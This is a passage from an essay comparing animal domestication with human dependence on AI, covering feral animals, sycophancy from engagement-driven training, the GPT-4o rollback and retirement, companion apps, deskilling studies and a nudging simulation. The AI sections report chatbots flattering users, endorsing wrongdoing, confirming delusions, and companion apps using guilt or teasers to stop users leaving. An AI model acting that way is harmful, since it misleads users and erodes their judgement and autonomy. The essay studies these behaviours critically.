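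Even where an old trait returns, the genes behind it may be new. Farmers bred rice that holds on to its seeds until harvest. Weedy rice in the United States drops its seeds again because of changes outside the main gene that farming altered. In South-East Asia, however, weedy rice regained the old version of that gene at least partly by crossing with wild rice. Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016) found in *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken* that selection in the Kauai chickens acted mostly on different genes from those that domestication had changed.

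Some domestic traits survive in feral animals because they are useful. Among the feral Soay sheep on a Scottish island, males with one copy of a gene variant for small horns mate less but live longer, and do well overall. The gut bacteria of feral chickens also keep some resistance to farm antibiotics.

Researchers still do not know how much of feral behaviour is inherited. A feral rooster is warier than a farm rooster, but it has also spent its life around predators. Many studies also compare feral animals with domestic breeds that were not their ancestors, so researchers may mistake an old difference between breeds for a change in the wild. There is good evidence that populations can regain independence, but much weaker evidence about which changes made that possible.

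### Is dependence a kind of subjection?

If independence is always better, the bulldog and the Merino are simply victims, and the kindest policy might be to stop breeding them. The legal scholar Gary Francione takes roughly that view of all domestic animals. He thinks people should care for those already alive but breed no more, because such animals will always be vulnerable and depend on people for nearly everything.

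Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject this in *Zoopolis* (2011). They argue that dependence is a normal part of life and no disgrace. Everyone depends on others as a child, and most people do again when they are ill or old. They draw on writing about disability to describe "dependent agency", in which someone acts on their own wishes with help from people who know them well enough to understand those wishes. A person with a severe intellectual disability can shape their life in this way, and they think a dog or a sheep can too. A ewe that needs shearing can still show which companions she likes, where she wants to graze and whom she trusts. Donaldson and Kymlicka think the wrong lies in ignoring these preferences. They would make domestic animals fellow citizens, with rights to care and with people to speak for them.

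Donaldson and Kymlicka are right that needing help does not in itself put anyone under another's control. A diabetic who needs insulin is not controlled by the chemist. But the diabetic can usually go to another chemist, complain, or vote for a government that keeps the supply going. The ewe has none of these protections, and her one owner can withdraw the help at will. That is domination in Philip Pettit's sense, however attentive the owner is. Donaldson and Kymlicka largely accept this, since the rights they propose would limit what an owner may do. But a sheep cannot enforce a right, so other people have to do it for her, and somebody has to supervise them.

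On New Zealand sheep and beef farms, wool fell from 13% of gross cash income in 2007 to 7% in 2017 while the cost of shearing rose, according to *Modelling a Transition from Purebred Romney to Fully Shedding Wiltshire–Romney Crossbred*. Some farmers now shear for the animals' welfare rather than for the money. The sheep need shearing as much as before, but their owners have less financial reason to do it, so the sheep must rely on the law or the farmer's conscience. Farmers can also remove the need for shearing by crossing their flocks with Wiltshire sheep, which shed their wool. This would eventually restore an ability that earlier farmers bred out of sheep, if owners decide it is worth the cost.

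## AI assistants and companions: attachment and the selection of pleasing models

People talk to chatbots voluntarily, because chatbots answer at once, at any hour, and are usually kind. This makes conversational AI the nearest human counterpart to the scraps that may have drawn wolves to hunters' camps. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, mostly with general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

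The comparison with wolves fails in one important way, because the scraps stayed the same while the wolves changed. AI models change several times a year, and developers choose the changes partly by what keeps users coming back. The shepherd on Kythera who brought hay to his free-ranging sheep would be a closer match if he could have tried a thousand kinds of hay and kept whichever drew the most sheep.

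### From a thumbs-up to the next model

When people use a chatbot, some give an answer a thumbs-up, some keep talking and some leave. The developer trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer then runs an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others keep the old one. If users with the new version use the chatbot more, that version usually replaces the old one, and its conversations supply data for the next round.

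*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. The team built 15 versions and, after the launch in July 2024, tested eight of them on the public for a week each. Seven of the eight raised engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users did with them. The team calls updating the chatbot "herding", after Meta's Llama models.

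Meta's main reward signal came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two answers. Users' behaviour had a smaller role. The team predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to help choose training examples.

A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the training data. Reward models of the kind Meta used give each answer a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

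1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but blunter one 55% of the time, so the agreeable answer scores about 0.2 points higher. Suppose the developer then generates eight answers to each question, each equally likely to be agreeable or blunt, and trains the chatbot only on the one that scores highest. If the answers are otherwise equal, that one will be agreeable unless all eight are blunt, which happens once in 256 times. Real answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, so the effect in one round would be much weaker, but it could build up over repeated rounds, as tameness did in the Siberian foxes.

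This kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), may encourage sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters reward agreement, the reward model will score agreement highly, and further training amplifies the tendency to agree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

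The loop may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Some researchers have found it in models before any preference training, though the result did not hold for OpenAI's early models. The same paper cites a comparison of 17 models in which preference training increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. A developer can therefore improve a model in ways that work against the loop.

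### What flattery does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The news site The Decoder describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

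In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced they had been right and about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In another experiment, people read advice about an invented quarrel. Knowing that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

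The comparison chatbot disapproved of what the user had done, so some of the difference in the results may come from criticism rather than flattery. Participants also had only one conversation, and those who said they would come back might not have done so.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, participants with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

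That drop faintly resembles what happens to acacia ants, which can't digest other sugar after eating the acacia's nectar. But a drop of a fifth of a point is much less severe than losing the ability to enjoy other people's company, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over months.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic style got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who followed these votes would release the sycophantic model, even though 45% of the people chose another style.

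### GPT-4o: withdrawn, defended, retired

OpenAI came close to selecting a model for how well it pleased users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

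Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It began to withdraw the update within four days of starting the release, and later called the launch "the wrong call". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

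OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. That is a sensible place to interrupt the loop, because popularity alone would no longer decide which models are released. But it depends on the company being willing to overrule its customers, who pushed back hard in the next episode.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. In a petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, users argued that paying customers should decide which model they use. The #keep4o movement called the decision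 a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026). Other users started to build their own versions, as *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports. OpenAI retired the model as planned, though software developers could still use it.

There is little evidence that these users were like captives defending their captor. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so they were not defending that version, although The Decoder describes even the ordinary GPT-4o as known for pleasing people. In OpenAI's account of the retirement (2026), subscribers said they liked the model's warmth and needed more time to move creative work to another model. People also complain when a company discontinues their accounting software, so complaints alone are not evidence of love.

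OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's appeal, because free users could not choose it. Even 0.1% of several hundred million people would be several hundred thousand.

The episode is better evidence about power. OpenAI removed the model, brought it back and removed it again, and each time users could only make requests. In Philip Pettit's terms, the company had unchecked power over something users relied on. Unlike a Merino ewe, they could switch to a rival, which is enough for someone who wants help with a novel but less useful to someone attached to a particular model. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research in which users of the companion app Replika reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026)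 found that changes in a companion's behaviour could distress people who had got used to its affection.

The protesters also influenced the models that everyone else got. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including the models' personality and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The protesters lost GPT-4o, but OpenAI built some of what they liked about it into its successors. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists one of those successors, GPT-5.1, as retired on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

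### How many people become attached?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large trials of this question, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

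Most people showed little dependence. The average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use could be a symptom of loneliness rather than its cause.

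The randomised comparisons fit badly with the idea that more intimacy means more dependence. At average levels of use, people assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. People who used the emotionally expressive voice were less dependent than people who typed. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the decline.

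Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial and controlled the chatbot's warmth directly, by adjusting the internal calculations of one of Meta's models to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Although they were enjoying the conversations less, people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to have AI companionship in future, by about 6 points in each case. The four weeks brought no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health.

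A developer who judges a model by single answers or first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm one later on. Meta's week-long tests are better but still short. The loop also has a natural limit. People liked a moderately warm model best and were put off by the warmest, so selection for pleasing models should level off before they become gushing. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level people liked best.

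The researchers also sorted the trial's participants by how their feelings changed. About 23%, including some who had cold versions of the chatbot, showed what they call signals of dependency, wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one produced one extra case for every 23 users, or about four percentage points. Using a warm version for emotional conversations produced one extra case for every 11 users, compared with using a cold version for political ones.

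The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. However, the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell whether using the app reduced time with people or having less company led people to the app. About a quarter of those they reached had stopped using it, so many users can leave, though those who had used it most intensively at the start were less likely to quit.

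*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard. Relief can also occur alongside dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes "satisfied dependents" who report both less loneliness and more problematic use. A 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found that chatting daily with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

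On this evidence, mild attachment is fairly common and serious dependence is unusual. But the trials are a poor guide to the heaviest users. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT study averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user among them averaged less than half an hour. Surveys include people who talk to a companion for hours, but they cannot separate the companion's effects from the reasons people turned to it.

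### Saying goodbye

Attraction becomes manipulation most clearly when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people said goodbye in roughly 11 to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of very long conversations on some of those chatbots. A company can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

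The team tested six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then checked the apps' replies for tactics such as guilt, pressure, and hints of something worth staying for.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
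| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

To find out whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. After a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. Among the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, as if the chatbot might be hurt.

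None of this is coercion in Robert Nozick's sense, because a user who closes the app is no worse off. Even the reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm is only text. These replies are still manipulation, because they delay people who have already decided to leave and don't make the conversation any better. A chatbot that people return to because they enjoy it or find it useful is merely attractive, even if they return often.

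Sycophancy can fall on either side of that line. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day and gets it has no complaint, but someone who wants an honest opinion and gets comfort instead has been misled. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", and these participants could not allow for its flattery because they took it for a neutral verdict.

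The farewell study does not establish that anyone designed these replies. Users create many of the characters on these apps, and the human conversations used to train models include plenty of clingy goodbyes. Even if nobody intends it, a line that keeps people talking will spread when the developer selects for talking time, as in any other unintended selection. But a company that has seen the figures and leaves the line in is choosing to keep it. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so they are avoidable, at least for a company that sold no premium extras at the time.

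In the team's last experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more likely to want to drop the app and to speak badly of it, and needy or controlling language had the strongest effect. In the earlier experiment, people stayed longest when the app hinted that it had one more thing to say. Only 4% of those who wrote back to that message reacted badly, compared with 33% for the message about grabbing the user's arm. A company that selected for time spent and against complaints would therefore lose the crude tactics first and keep the ones that users hardly notice.

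## Skills and decisions handed to AI

Someone who quits a companion app loses some company, but a doctor, student or programmer who gives up AI also has to take back the work it did. Their ability to quit depends on what they can still do unaided.

If people rely on AI, their skills may fade for lack of practice, beginners may never learn them, and people who still have a skill may stop using it and let the AI decide. A doctor whose skill has faded can probably recover it by practising, but a trainee who never learned needs a teacher. Unlike the silkworm's failure to climb for food, these losses aren't inherited, so each generation could learn the skills afresh as long as there is still someone to teach them.

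### Doctors working without their detector

The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detectors mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before each introduced a detector and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 after.

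The examinations done without AI were not chosen at random, so other things may have changed too. For example, if doctors began to reserve the detector for the patients most likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer growths to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but a seasonal or longer-term trend could still explain some of it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

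| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group clearly changed between the first and last phases. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same. These figures make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely for experienced doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

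The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

That would be good news about exit, but nobody has observed a recovery. The Norwegian team did not test the doctors unaided during the AI phase, so their unaided skill may never have declined. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the detector than without it and may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the detector was removed, and the group had gained well over a year of practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after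 AI was introduced.

Even if AI caused the whole Polish decline, those doctors kept about four-fifths of their unaided detection rate. The decline is serious for patients whose growths they missed, but the doctors could still work without AI.

### Students who practised with answers on tap

The Polish doctors had learned their job before they started using AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied roughly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were still learning mathematics. The team assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some students had GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers. The rest had only their textbooks and notes. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

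Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that in practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% better than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% better. In the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the group without AI, and the GPT Tutor group did about the same as the group without AI.

Scores were low all round, so the 17% drop amounted to only about five marks in a hundred, according to a reanalysis, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026). It also notes that students took the exam minutes after practising, in the same session, so the exam measured what they took from one lesson rather than what they remembered later. The tutor prevented the drop, but students who used it learned no more than those with a textbook, despite doing more than twice as well in practice.

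The researchers wrote that the GPT Base students used the chatbot as a "crutch". PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* adds that the students copied its wrong answers along with the right ones and misjudged how much they had learned. Students who don't notice that they are learning less have no reason to change their habits.

Other studies mostly point the same way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It found that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, nearly twice the loss in Turkey. Restricted access had no clear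 effect in that experiment. So access to direct answers does not always harm learning, and restricting it may not help.

How people use the AI probably matters more. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 American adults worked through 11 fraction problems, and about half of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the others. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%.

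Most of the loss in the fractions experiment was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost exactly the same as people without AI. The groups had scored about equally well on a short test beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

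People are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so missed practice and unwillingness to try are likelier causes of their worse performance. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for everyone else. Their pay did not depend on their answers, though, and irritation at losing a helper may explain some of the skipping. Liu and colleagues think that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take. If so, handing over one problem makes the next feel harder to do alone. But they tested people only once, right after removing the AI, so the effect might have been gone by the next day. However, they cite a trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse later.

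### Programmers learning a new tool

Working adults also have to learn, often on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half had a chatbot that could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

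The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The other group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. More surprisingly, the AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

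| How they used the AI | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

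These groups are tiny, and better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the two people with the highest scores also let the AI write their code. Unlike the four who delegated everything, they then asked how it worked, which took less than five minutes more.

But nothing in the task required those extra minutes, and people take shortcuts even when told not to. In the experiment's first trial run, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in a second run with stricter warnings.

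The chatbot was GPT-4o, and programmers have since moved to agents that write and run whole programs with much less discussion. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. In a November 2026 survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that when they use AI they read less documentation, learn fewer new languages and more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. But they reported almost no change in how much they solve hard problems on their own.

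### Letting the AI decide

A person can also keep a skill and not use it. Someone who can write a letter may still let a chatbot write the one that ends their relationship. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

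They call people disempowered to the extent that those people hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the team mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases include an AI confirming a user's delusion about a government plot and a user handing over decisions in many parts of life.

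Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. People hand over most of their technical work with little risk to their own judgement, and the risk is concentrated in questions where nobody else can know the right answer for them.

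The team also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had taken on false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then came back to say "it wasn't me".

These figures are rough. In tests, the model's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. The reported rates of actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next and many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice will not return to tell it.

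In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, risky conversations (those with moderate or severe potential) got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often including regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but a user who has come to believe in a nonexistent plot against him may be grateful for the help and rate it highly. In the same sample, the share of risky conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed.

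Handing a decision to AI doesn't necessarily make it harder to make the next one alone. Most people who ask a chatbot what to say to their sister could manage without it. A few perhaps could not, such as those who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. These people find it hard to stop using the chatbot less because they have lost a skill than because they have nobody else to ask.

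### Recommendations that narrow a person's choices

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) worry about what happens when people take this kind of advice all their lives. They use "domestication" to describe a future in which people have their basic needs met but little control over anything else. This use of the term covers the living conditions of well-kept domestic animals but not the breeding that produced them.

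An AI that does what its user intends may still be unsafe, because intentions can change. A system that succeeds by satisfying people may succeed more easily if their wishes become simpler. People might not notice this change, because they can feel in control when they are not.

To illustrate this, they simulated a person who chooses among four options 10,000 times. One option always pays 1. The others pay 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time, and 100 once in a hundred times. All four average 1, so there is no reason to prefer any of them. An AI watches the person choose at random and, after each reward r, updates its estimate V of that option's value:

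new V = V + 0.1 × (r − V).

A payout of 100 lifts the estimate for the riskiest option from near 0 to about 10. The estimate then takes 22 choices without a payout to drop below 1, and in the meantime the option looks far better than it is. Because of such swings, the AI rated the four options best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, in order of rising risk, instead of 25% each. It favoured some options without good reason even though it observed every reward correctly.

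In the next version, there is no AI, and the person's liking for each of the four options drifts at random. The person keeps choosing all four. When the AI is added back, it slightly raises the value of whichever option it currently rates highest. Each nudge is only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but by the end the person chooses one option almost every time.

So small a nudge can matter because repeated nudges in the same direction add up, while random pushes partly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of one unit each, a value has typically moved by about 100 units (the square root of 10,000). The same number of nudges of 1/200 of a unit, all in one direction, moves it by 50. At ten recommendations a day, 10,000 would take less than three years. Once an option is ahead, the AI also recommends it more, which puts it further ahead.

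The AI in this simulation tells no lies and makes no threats, so the result is a clear example of control without coercion. But it depends on assumptions that make narrowing almost inevitable:

- The nudge changes how much the person values an option, whether or not the advice contains any information. Real advice often has no such effect.
- The person never gets bored. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, people's enjoyment of the warm ones faded within weeks.
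- There is only one adviser, and no friend, rival product or new option ever interrupts it.
- The four options are equally good to begin with, so the person loses variety but no reward.

The last assumption affects whether the result is harmful. Someone who ends up at the same restaurant every Friday has also narrowed their choices, and may be happy with that. The loss becomes serious if the favourite option gets worse and the person no longer considers the others. Best-seller lists and habit can also produce the same feedback, so the simulation is not specific to AI.

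The simulation does show that a system can do what its user wants at every step and still leave the user with fewer options. Mitelut and colleagues also argue that AI systems will necessarily develop in this direction, but a simulation with four options and one AI that advises constantly cannot prove that. Their remedy, a fixed limit on how far the AI could change an option's value, preserved the simulated person's choices, as they admit it was bound to. With real people, someone would have to measure the AI's influence and set the limit.

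### Skills that nobody misses

People have long handed skills to tools. Few shop assistants could add up a long bill in their heads, and few drivers can find their way by the stars. Sharma and colleagues use navigation by the stars as an example of a skill whose loss takes no power away from anyone, because satellite navigation gets people where they want to go. Mitelut and colleagues consider a broader objection, that giving up abilities in exchange for safety is normal, as when single cells joined to form bodies. They reply that somebody would have to decide for everyone how much to give up, and that handing nearly everything to AI may never be safe.

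For most single skills, the comparison with calculators is a good answer to alarm about handing skills to AI. It is weaker for skills that other skills build on. Liu and colleagues note that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. Relying on calculators is also unusually safe because they are cheap, many companies make them, they work without an internet connection, and schools still teach arithmetic. Losing a skill leaves people unable to stop relying on a tool only when protections like these are missing.

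One danger is that the same AI fails everywhere at once. Patients can go elsewhere if one hospital's detector breaks, but that won't help if every hospital in the country uses the same detector and an update makes it miss one type of growth. Comparing hospitals wouldn't reveal the error, and the doctors would all be out of practice at spotting growths themselves.

Skills can also be lost when trained people retire and nobody replaces them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that current data track how people use the skills they have much better than whether newcomers are acquiring any. A profession could therefore look more productive every year until its last fully trained members left. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

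Tests that ban AI may help to prevent this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose records most strongly suggested that AI was doing their practice improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who had qualified for the major student contests, which ban AI. The contests may select people who would have learned anyway, but they still show who can do the work without AI.

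The hardest loss to repair is the ability to check the AI's work, because without it people may not know that anything is wrong. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), beginners built a working application, some of them with unrestricted AI. The researchers then secretly removed the code that made the program wait for a reply and undo a failed change. The application still seemed to work under good conditions. Beginners who had relied on the AI looked for the fault in the on-screen buttons because they had never had to understand the code behind them. A company staffed entirely by such programmers could cancel its AI subscription, but it would then have nobody able to repair its software, and its supplier would know this when negotiating a renewal.

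## Working horses after the tractor, and people after automation

A company that cannot repair its own software still has money that its supplier wants. Working horses had little to offer except work, and engines took over most of that work within about forty years in the twentieth century.

The number of horses on American farms peaked at 21.4 million at the start of 1915, according to *Show Less Horses*, a newspaper notice from 1944. Mules went on increasing until 1925, when there were 5.9 million. The official census counted the two together, along with donkeys, and USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives these totals for the 48 adjoining states:

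| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1880 | 12.2 |
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1910 | 24.0 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1959 | 2.9 |

The number of horses fell by 88% between 1920 and 1959. Before that, it had grown almost sixfold in eighty years, while steam engines and railways spread across the country. Trains carried goods to a station, and horses hauled them the rest of the way, so more trains meant more work for horses. Anyone judging by this growth in 1910 would have concluded that machines were good for horses.

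### Why the numbers fell

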